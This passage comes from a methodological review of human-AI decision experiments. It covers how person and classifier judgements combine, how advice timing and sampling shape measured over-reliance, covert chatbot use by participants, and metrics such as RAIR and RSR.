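Participants never saw an AI's answer. The researchers combined the recorded answers afterwards, using a statistical model that weighted each choice by its confidence. The model also estimated a *latent correlation*, which measures how much two sources of answers favour the same categories on the same image, beyond what the right answer would explain. It was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Combining a person's answers with a classifier's was therefore more useful than their average scores would suggest.

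### When a mixed pair wins

Steyvers and colleagues also derived when a person and a machine together beat two people or two machines. In a simplified form of their model, each judge has a strength, which is how far their score for the right category stands above their scores for the wrong ones, relative to random variation. Call the person's strength *h*, the machine's *m*, and the correlation between the two judges in a pair ρ. The strength of each pair, if a formula combines the two judgements in the best way, is:

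- two people: h × √(2 / (1 + ρ))
- two machines: m × √(2 / (1 + ρ))
- one of each: √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

The pair with the greatest strength is the most accurate. The table converts some strengths into accuracy on a choice between 16 categories. It uses the correlations that the researchers used for their predictions, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines, and varies the correlation between person and machine.

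| | Machine somewhat better, correlation 0.33 | Machine much better, correlation 0.33 | Machine somewhat better, correlation 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| One machine | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| Two people | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Two machines | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| One of each | 82% | 90% | 76% |

When the machine scores 75% and makes fairly different errors from the person, the person is a better partner for it than a second machine, even though the person scores 16 points lower. When the machine scores 87%, a second machine is a slightly better partner. If the machine scores 75% but its errors resemble the person's, adding the person raises accuracy by only 1 point.

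The middle column also shows that the choice of comparison matters. A mixed pair that scores 90% beats one machine at 87%, which counts as complementarity, but it scores lower than a pair of machines. Steyvers and colleagues used a harder test, counting a success only when the mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

They applied this test to 320 combinations of noise level, amount of retraining and pairs of classifiers. The mixed pair won only within a fairly narrow range where the person and the machine had similar accuracy, roughly as the model predicted. The model also predicts a wider range if their judgements are uncorrelated, but the mixed pair still wouldn't win if the gap in accuracy were large enough. AlexNet, for example, was sometimes so inaccurate that a second person was a better partner. Within the range, though, a machine that was less accurate than people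 could still help a person more than a second person would.

Confidence ratings improved the combinations. At the highest noise level, a mixed pair scored 64% when the model used only the two answers, and 75% when the model also used both sides' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse.

### How researchers use the dataset now

Several recent papers use ImageNet-16H to test methods of combining judgements. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) built short lists of possible answers from the human responses and had VGG-19 revise the lists. At the highest noise level, the most common human answer was right for 72% of images. The revised lists contained the right category 88% of the time, with an average of 1.36 categories each. Lists made by the classifier alone had to average 1.48 categories to contain the right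 one as often.

Many of these studies compare formulas using recorded or simulated human answers, which avoids the expense of recruiting new participants. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) draws one of the recorded human answers for each image and combines it with VGG-19's output. *PLACO* (2026) simulates people of a chosen accuracy and combines their answers with those of a classifier with only 43% accuracy. Such studies assume that people would give the same answers if they were working with the AI. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using two sets of human answers to the same images, one from people who saw no AI output and one from people who saw the AI's set of plausible categories.

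Two experiments have given people advice on these kinds of images, with different results. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers retrained VGG-19 to perform below, near or above human accuracy, and assigned 44 people to each version. All three versions improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than they were. People scored close to what they would have if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

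Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to classify 50 images, with recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Workers scored 79% when their use of the AI was private and 76% when an evaluator could see how often they switched to its answer. They would have scored at least 6 points higher by always copying the AI. Participants in the earlier experiment saw how confident the AI was in each category and learned the right answer after every image, which probably helped them judge when to follow the AI.

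### Combining separate answers by formula

If a formula can combine the two answers, an experimenter can measure what the person adds without relying on the person to judge the advice. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simple formula of this kind. For a choice between options A and B, it gives the probability that A is right as

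P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M))

Each *x* is a judge's confidence, positive if the judge chose A and negative if they chose B. The researchers fit the weights, β, to cases with known answers, so a judge whose confidence better predicts accuracy gets more weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for the person and 2 for the machine, and β₀ is 0. If the person chooses A with confidence 0.9 and the machine chooses B with confidence 0.3, the probability of A is 57%, so the combined decision is A. If the machine's confidence is 0.8 instead, the probability of A falls to 33% and the combined decision is B.

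The researchers tested the formula on BrainBench, in which the judge sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract and has to pick the one with the real results. They compared 171 neuroscientists, who judged three abstracts each, with three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human answer still improved every team of one, two or three models, and a model gained more from a human partner than from another model. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, teams with a human were no longer reliably better.

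The accuracy gap was small partly by design. Yáñez and colleagues avoided some BrainBench items on which language models beat experts by a wider margin, and chose Llama 2 over more accurate models, because a much stronger machine might leave the human nothing to add. Their result shows that people can contribute when they are somewhat less accurate than the AI, but not that neuroscientists would improve a leading model today.

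The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a larger study of the same kind. Medical professionals and five AI models gave over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 short case descriptions with known answers, and researchers used these diagnoses to simulate groups of different sizes. Groups of AI models beat 85% of the human diagnosticians, but mixed groups did best. When the AI models failed, a human often gave the correct diagnosis. The researchers note that the cases were written descriptions, not real patients.

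Neither study asked people to respond to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. In the other, the person and the AI answered separately, and a second person's answer settled any disagreement. The tie-break arrangement was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

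The difference came from how people handled disagreement with the AI. When the AI was right and the person had first answered differently, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person disagreed with the AI 47% of the time, but wrong advice was less common.

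Berger and colleagues give a formula for each arrangement. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone's errors are independent, the tie-break gives

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 83%

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. For advised people who switch and resist at the rates above, the result is

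(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.34) = 75%

The same people and AI are therefore more accurate together than the AI alone (80%) in one arrangement and less accurate in the other. However, the independence assumption overstates the accuracy of the tie-break. In the real data, the second person was right only 47% of the time when the AI had wrongly disagreed with the first person, which suggests that cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

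The comparison also favours the tie-break because the tie-break uses an extra person in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers only simulated these tie-breaks, by pairing answers that people had given alone. Someone who knew that a colleague and an AI disagreed might take more care, or might guess which answer came from the AI. People might also put less effort into a first answer, or report their confidence differently, if they knew that a formula would combine their answer with an AI's.

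Answers that people give alone can also understate what they could achieve with advice. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes knowledge that a person has but uses only when something the AI does brings it to mind. Almog chose the ImageNet-16H images partly because some of them can draw on this kind of knowledge. For example, a person who can't make out a blurred shape may recognise it after the AI suggests "bear", but the answer they gave alone would show only the mistake.

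## Building the advice, ordering the steps and forming comparison groups

When people decide for themselves how to use advice, rather than having a formula combine it with their answers, their scores depend on the kind of advice they get, when they see it and whom the experimenter compares them with. Each of these design choices can create over-reliance or hide it.

### Real and simulated advice

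*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Fifteen used a real AI, and seven used a simulated one whose predictions the experimenters made up.

Advice from a real model includes the mistakes that model actually makes, so it suits experiments on how people would cope with that model. But the cases the model gets wrong may differ from the rest. If people often accept its wrong advice, they may be poor at spotting mistakes, or those cases may be hard for people too.

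With simulated advice, an experimenter can show the same case with right advice to some participants and wrong advice to others, so that any difference between the groups comes from the advice, not from the difficulty of the case. But invented mistakes may not resemble real ones. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. Their simulated AI found this ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it always failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested a replacement for the ingredient with the second most. Participants could therefore catch every mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, which is unlikely to be true of a real system.

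In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) trained a large set of simple models to predict people's incomes, reoffending and dating choices. For each task, they kept the 30 to 36 models that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Every participant therefore saw advice from real models that made real mistakes, but each model's accuracy was fixed at 70%.

### How many mistakes to show

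Showing more wrong advice gives better measurements of over-reliance, but it may also change how people treat the AI.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that session length matters too. Many experiments give people 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, and bored participants may stop checking the advice. The researchers asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and pick the occupation of the person described from a list of five, with a real model's prediction on the screen. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, and shuffled both the blocks and the order within them. This kept the AI's accuracy at 80% in every block and let the researchers measure over-reliance ten times, as the share of participants who accepted each block's wrong prediction.

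Among people who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points over the session. They also spent less time on each task. Boredom could explain this, but so could people trusting the AI more as they got used to it. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. These participants did not over-rely less, but some complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tedious. The experiment was also small, with about 12 people in each of four groups. Still, if over-reliance rises during a session, the average from a 50-task experiment is not directly comparable with the average from a 20-task experiment.

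People can become less willing to use an AI as they notice more of its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who had seen the AI make one, three or five errors offered an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, to use it. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned how good their adviser was only if they saw the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

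Participants can find some mistakes in advice obvious without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where participants judged ages from photographs, the advice sometimes contradicted a judgement they were almost certain of, and they barely changed their estimate. On the next photograph, they changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. The apparent mistake may have made them less willing to follow the advice, but people who are often certain may also respond less to advice in general.

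To prevent such reactions, the researcher can warn participants. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants learned that the AI was 85% accurate and might miss images that look easy to a person. The warning stops one odd mistake from dominating the results, but it also makes the experiment less like everyday use, where people rarely get one.

### Advice that is almost always wrong

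Some experimenters use mainly or only wrong advice to measure the harm it does. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice lowered non-experts' accuracy in an art task from 51% to 34%, and professionals' accuracy in a dermatology task from 51% to 44%.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

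In the first experiment, participants with AI access could ask the live model each question. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, while people without AI declined 36%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people with AI declined 3% of the questions and people without it declined 44%. Across all groups without a bonus for accuracy, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly and people without it 27.5%. Small payments for accuracy reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

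These experiments are good evidence that people will accept a wrong answer from an AI when they could have given the right one themselves. Mostly correct advice would have hidden this, because accepting it just as readily would have raised their scores.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, because participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Three leading models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions, so someone used to a better chatbot had some reason to believe the answer. The experiments measure what people lose by trusting an AI that fails, but they do not show that this trust was unreasonable.

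This design also cannot show whether access to AI helps or harms overall, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. People in this study got 9.2% of questions right when the AI was wrong. If they got 90% right when it was right (an invented figure), they would beat the unaided score of 27.5% as long as the AI was right on more than about 23% of questions. A different choice of questions could therefore reverse the conclusion.

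If all the advice is wrong, a participant who rejects everything does as well as one who can tell right advice from wrong, so an experiment needs a mixture of both kinds of advice to distinguish the two participants. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one such experiment, a difficult quiz in which a chatbot gave some correct answers and some invented ones. The researchers could therefore measure how well people told correct answers from invented ones separately from how willing they were to accept any answer.

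### When the advice appears

Advice can appear with the case, after the participant gives a first answer, when the participant asks for it, or after a delay. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer before showing the advice and 4 showed the advice with the case; some used both orders.

Recording people's first answers lets researchers see whether the advice changed their minds. Berger and colleagues used some datasets with first answers and some without. Where first answers were available, they counted how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Where they weren't, the researchers estimated this rate using a group that had no AI. For example, if 60% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case and only 36% of the advised group do, the advice seems to have changed the answers of 24 of every 60 people who would have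 disagreed, or 40%. This method gives an average for each case but can't identify who changed their mind.

But asking for a first answer can also change what people do with the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them. The AI gave a likelihood for every finding and flagged it with a red triangle if the likelihood was at least 60%.

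The researchers used the 60% threshold to test for *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees. A finding just above the threshold is barely more likely to be present than one just below it, so if radiologists report the one above much more often, the flag itself is probably influencing them.

| | Advice at once | Advice after a first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
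| Jump in reports at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right\* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong\* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

\* On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

Radiologists who saw the advice at once followed the flags more, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the advice, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They may have become anchored to their own answers, or found it tiresome to reopen a case they had finished. A two-step experiment may therefore make people look more resistant to AI than they would be if they saw the advice straight away.

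The experiment shows less about which order leads to better diagnoses. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%. That is higher than either group's score and nearly as high as the AI's 94%, so overall accuracy is not very informative here. Evidence from laypeople is also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which answering first slightly improved predictions and another that detected no anchoring.

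### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected that people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it. To change this, they tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that interrupt a quick decision. One made participants answer before seeing the advice, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and with a condition without AI.

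The table gives results from 199 people for the first part of the task, finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had never seen the wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and both groups stayed below the AI's 75%. The figures imply that on the meals where the AI was right, people who had to think first were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The researchers found no significant differences among the three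 forcing functions, so the experiment does not show whether a first answer works better than a delay or a button.

When participants get advice only on request, those who ask may differ from those who don't, so the groups are no longer random if the experimenter drops people who never asked. This mattered little in the film experiments, because participants without payments for accuracy asked for advice on more than five of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also ran a version in which the advice appeared automatically, and people without these payments declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 2% when they had to ask. Unrequested advice therefore had much the same effect, although this compares two separate experiments.

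Asking people to rate their confidence may change their behaviour. In the one film experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every answer, people without AI or payments declined 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. The researchers suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess.

A more radical option is never to show the AI's answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence behind it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The last group made better decisions than the other two. Its answers matched fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than those of the group that saw the predictions, but also slightly fewer of the right ones. However, two of the groups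 never saw a prediction, so when their answers matched it, they may simply have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence.

### Comparing different people or the same people

In a *between-person* design, each participant works in one condition and the experimenter compares groups. Some participants are much better at the task than others, so the groups must be large to even out the differences. In a *within-person* design, each participant works both with and without the AI. Their own skill cancels out of the comparison, so the experimenter needs fewer people. The disadvantage is *carry-over*, where working in one condition affects behaviour in the next.

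An experiment in Argentina provides evidence of carry-over. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who had not. The researchers wanted to know whether people learn from using AI, but the result also suggests that the unaided scores of people who have just used AI are not a clean measure of how people do without it.

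Randomising the order of the conditions only partly solves this problem. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by 10 points, and people who start with it keep 4 of those points after they lose it. They show a gain of 6 points, while people who start without the AI show the full 10, so the average gain is 8 points instead of 10. The experimenter can check for this by comparing people only on the condition they did first, although this discards half the data.

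Carry-over may also have affected the meal experiment, in which each participant worked in two conditions chosen at random from nine. Someone who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice in the first half of the session may have kept forming their own answer first in the second half, which would make the designs look more alike than they are.

People who judge the same case twice may remember it the second time. Medical researchers therefore often leave a gap, commonly of several weeks, between readings with and without AI. This *washout period* lets memories of particular images fade, but it does not erase what the reader has learned from the AI about how to read images. Researchers can also avoid showing anyone the same case twice by giving half the readers cases 1 to 20 with AI and cases 21 to 40 without, and reversing this for the other half.

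Researchers in radiology often run *multi-reader, multi-case* studies, in which every reader judges every case. If each reader does this both with and without the AI, neither a skilled reader nor an easy image can favour one condition. Fogliato and colleagues had all 19 radiologists judge the same 40 X-rays, but each radiologist followed only one order of steps. The results might therefore reflect differences between the radiologists, though not between the X-rays. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, but one group had only 8 people, so one or two unusually stubborn members could have noticeably affected the results.

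### Why cases are a sample too

A large number of participants does not make up for a small number of cases. All 3,132 people in the film experiments answered the same six questions. Another 3,000 people would probably answer those questions similarly, but six different questions could give different percentages. The effect on "I don't know" answers is so large that it would probably appear with other questions too, though its exact size might differ.

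Suppose every participant judges every case both with and without AI, and the experimenter calculates the average gain from the AI. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

SE = √(p²/n + c²/m + e²/(nm))

*n* is the number of people and *m* is the number of cases. The gain varies between people by *p* and between cases by *c*, and *e* is the remaining randomness in individual answers. The table uses invented values of 10 percentage points for *p*, 20 for *c* and 60 for *e*. Leaving out the middle term means treating the *m* cases as the only ones of interest.

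| People | Cases | Standard error without the case term | Standard error with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 80 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

If 100 people judge 20 cases and gain 5 points on average, the gain is three standard errors above zero in an analysis without the case term, which looks like strong evidence. With the case term, it is only about one standard error above zero and could easily be due to the choice of cases. Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the standard error, while using four times as many cases nearly halves it.

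The gain from advice can easily vary by 20 points between cases, because advice tends to help where the AI is right and hurt where it is wrong. In the meal experiment, wrong advice shown at once lowered accuracy by 41 points. The main analyses of the meals and the X-rays allowed for variation between participants but not between cases. Their margins of error therefore apply to other people judging the same meals and X-rays, and are probably too narrow for new meals and X-rays.

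### Preregistration and attention checks

Researchers who *preregister* an experiment publish their predictions and planned analyses before they collect the data, so readers can see which predictions failed. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered four of their five experiments. They predicted that paying people for accuracy would make them say "I don't know" more often, and that this increase would be smaller for people who had AI. None of the three experiments that tested the second prediction confirmed it.

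Planning the analysis in advance also makes clear which comparisons were chosen before the results were known. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the advice at once reported 76% of the flagged findings that were not critical, while those who answered before seeing it reported 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Experts may resist anchoring when an animal's life is at stake, but the researchers acknowledge that they thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to test it.

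*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers claim a new effect only if results at least as strong would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. This stricter standard will be hard to meet in small experiments with professionals. Even with their limit of 10%, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the kind of anchoring they were looking for.

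The plan should also include rules for excluding participants, because they can affect some conditions more than others. In the meal experiment, the researchers dropped 49 of 260 people who had mostly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. Careless people who copied the AI would have been kept, since even its wrong suggestions were on the plate, but careless people who guessed would have been dropped. The rule may therefore have kept more careless people in the conditions with AI. Each person worked in two conditions, which probably limited the effect.

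*Attention checks* are questions that catch people who aren't reading. Tsuchiya and Baba built one into the advice by asking participants to select the features the AI had highlighted. This ensured that people read the advice, but it probably made them read it more carefully than they normally would.

Standard attention checks no longer guarantee that a participant is human. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 demonstration in which a fairly simple AI agent passed about 99.8% of them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a newer, video-based check that 98% of people on the recruitment platform Prolific passed, compared with only 17% of AI agents. This check may not work for long as agents improve.

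### Participants who secretly use AI

Human participants who consult a chatbot are a more common problem than fully automated ones. They do particular damage in these experiments because one of the scores is supposed to show what people can do alone. If some of the unaided group use AI, the group's score rises and the benefit of AI appears smaller. In a two-step design, a participant's first answer may come from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the experiment's AI. When that answer matches the AI's advice, the participant appears to have confirmed the advice independently.

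Cruces and colleagues measured AI use in both groups of their experiment. They told participants not to seek outside help, recorded when anyone left the page, and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the group without the assistant, 6% left direct traces of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, and another 7% left the page and then added a suspiciously large block of text. In the group with the assistant, 84% used it. Counting both kinds of evidence, AI use differed between the groups by 71 percentage points. If using AI raises scores by one standard deviation, the groups' average scores would therefore differ by only 0.71 standard deviations.

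The researchers kept the suspected users in the analysis, which makes their estimate of the benefit cautious. Removing them would have taken people out of only one group, and those people may be unusually keen on AI or unusually eager to win the bonus.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 45% of participants in one pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may not have been using AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. Based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, they estimated that 8% of participants used AI on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far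 too large to be due to chance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos recruited on Mechanical Turk before chatbots were common, so repeating their experiment there today could give quite different results.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 submissions to online studies from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI assistance among these workers may be higher, because most also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see.

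That 1% is reassuring for online research in general, but experiments on decision-making may attract more AI use. AI use was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, and decision-making experiments often set difficult questions and pay for correct answers. This may partly explain why Cruces and colleagues found a rate of 13% in their unaided group, although they also recruited participants elsewhere and used different detection methods.

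Preventing participants from using AI is difficult. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none appeared to, but only four people appeared to use it in the group that received no such request. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

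Chatbot use is hardest to detect in the simplest experiments. A participant who clicks "deceptive" because a chatbot judged a hotel review to be deceptive leaves no pasted text. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Experimenters can record when participants leave the page, but people also leave for other reasons. The surest method is to watch participants work, in person or by video, but this costs more and limits how many people can take part.

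Some researchers openly allow outside help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the 420 people who provided the human scores could search the internet or consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. That may be how people now work, but it means the "human" score already includes some help from AI.

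## Measuring reliance on yes-or-no decisions

When a participant answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again, the experimenter can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows them for an invented experiment with 1,000 decisions. The first answer and the advice are both right in 580 cases, only the first answer is right in 120, only the advice is right in 220, and neither is right in 80.

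| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared | 580 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to wrong advice | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to right advice | 132 |
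| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 88 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a mistake that the AI shared | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a mistake that the AI shared | 80 |

People are right 70% of the time on their own (580 + 120), and the AI is right 80% of the time (580 + 220). After seeing the advice, people are right in 802 cases (580 + 90 + 132), or 80.2%.

If a person and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must have given the same answer. The first two and last two rows are therefore the 660 cases of agreement, and the middle four are the 340 disagreements. The example assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, so two of the agreement rows are empty.

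### Six measures from the same decisions

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 822 out of 1,000, or 82%. It covers all eight patterns but does not distinguish right advice from wrong advice. It also counts matches where people had already chosen the advised answer, so someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it 66% of the time.

The *switch rate* avoids this by counting only disagreements. People switched to the AI's answer in 162 of 340 disagreements, or 48%. The rate also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so it would be the same if 30 of the switches had been good and 132 bad.

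Over-reliance and under-reliance take into account whether the advice is right. In their simplest form, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people end up following (110 of 200, or 55%), and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they don't follow (88 of 800, or 11%).

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such figures do not separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. In 80 of the 110 cases of over-reliance, the person had given the wrong answer before seeing the advice. The researchers therefore propose two measures that use only disagreements:

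- *Relative AI reliance (RAIR)*: of the cases where only the AI was right at first, the share in which the person switched. Here it is 132 / 220 = 0.60.
- *Relative self-reliance (RSR)*: of the cases where only the person was right at first, the share in which the person kept their answer. Here it is 90 / 120 = 0.75.

Neither measure uses the four patterns in which the person's first answer matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer from these cases whether the person relied on their own answer or the advice.

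Researchers can turn RAIR and RSR into measures of under-reliance and over-reliance by subtracting them from 1. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list in their review use a third denominator, all initial disagreements. The choice matters a great deal:

| Divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 110 / 200 = 55% | 88 / 800 = 11% |
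| Cases where only the person, or only the AI, was right | 30 / 120 = 25% | 88 / 220 = 40% |
| All disagreements | 30 / 340 = 9% | 88 / 340 = 26% |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that these people follow the AI too readily, but the other two rows suggest that they don't follow it enough.

Published experiments are split in the same way. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used what they call the traditional view, which classifies every final answer by whether it follows right or wrong advice. Another 10 used RAIR and RSR, which they call the appropriateness view. The other two used a "dominance" view, which names all eight patterns. These names can be confusing, because switching from a wrong answer to right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", although the other two views treat it as what people should do.

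The review also found that 13 of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Leaving out under-reliance is a problem when researchers test a way of reducing over-reliance, because a warning that made people ignore all advice would look like a complete success.

### When the pair beats the AI

The pair in the example beats the AI by just two decisions. Compared with copying the AI every time, people gain 90 right answers by rejecting wrong advice and lose 88 by rejecting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition, which holds as long as people don't change answers that the AI shares:

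RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

In the example, this is 0.75 × 120 = 90 on the left and 0.40 × 220 = 88 on the right. In a real experiment, a margin of 2 would be no evidence of complementarity, because chance would typically shift the difference between the two counts by about 13, even if all 1,000 decisions were independent. Doing better than people alone is much easier, since people made 132 good switches and only 30 bad ones.

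The condition also shows why RAIR and RSR are not enough to establish complementarity. Suppose a better AI is right in 84% of 1,000 cases. The AI and the person are both right in 600 cases, only the person is right in 100, only the AI is right in 240, and neither is right in 60. If RAIR and RSR stay at 0.60 and 0.75, final accuracy rises to 81.9%. But people now correct 75 of the AI's mistakes and reject 96 of its correct recommendations, so the pair scores 2.1 percentage points less than the AI alone and no longer achieves complementarity.

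### Separating discrimination from willingness to switch

A high RSR may mean that people recognise wrong advice, or only that they seldom change their minds. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates the two explanations. Berger and colleagues apply it to disagreements by treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as noise. The *hit rate* is the share of right advice people follow, which is RAIR. The *false alarm rate* is the share of wrong advice they follow, which is 1 − RSR.

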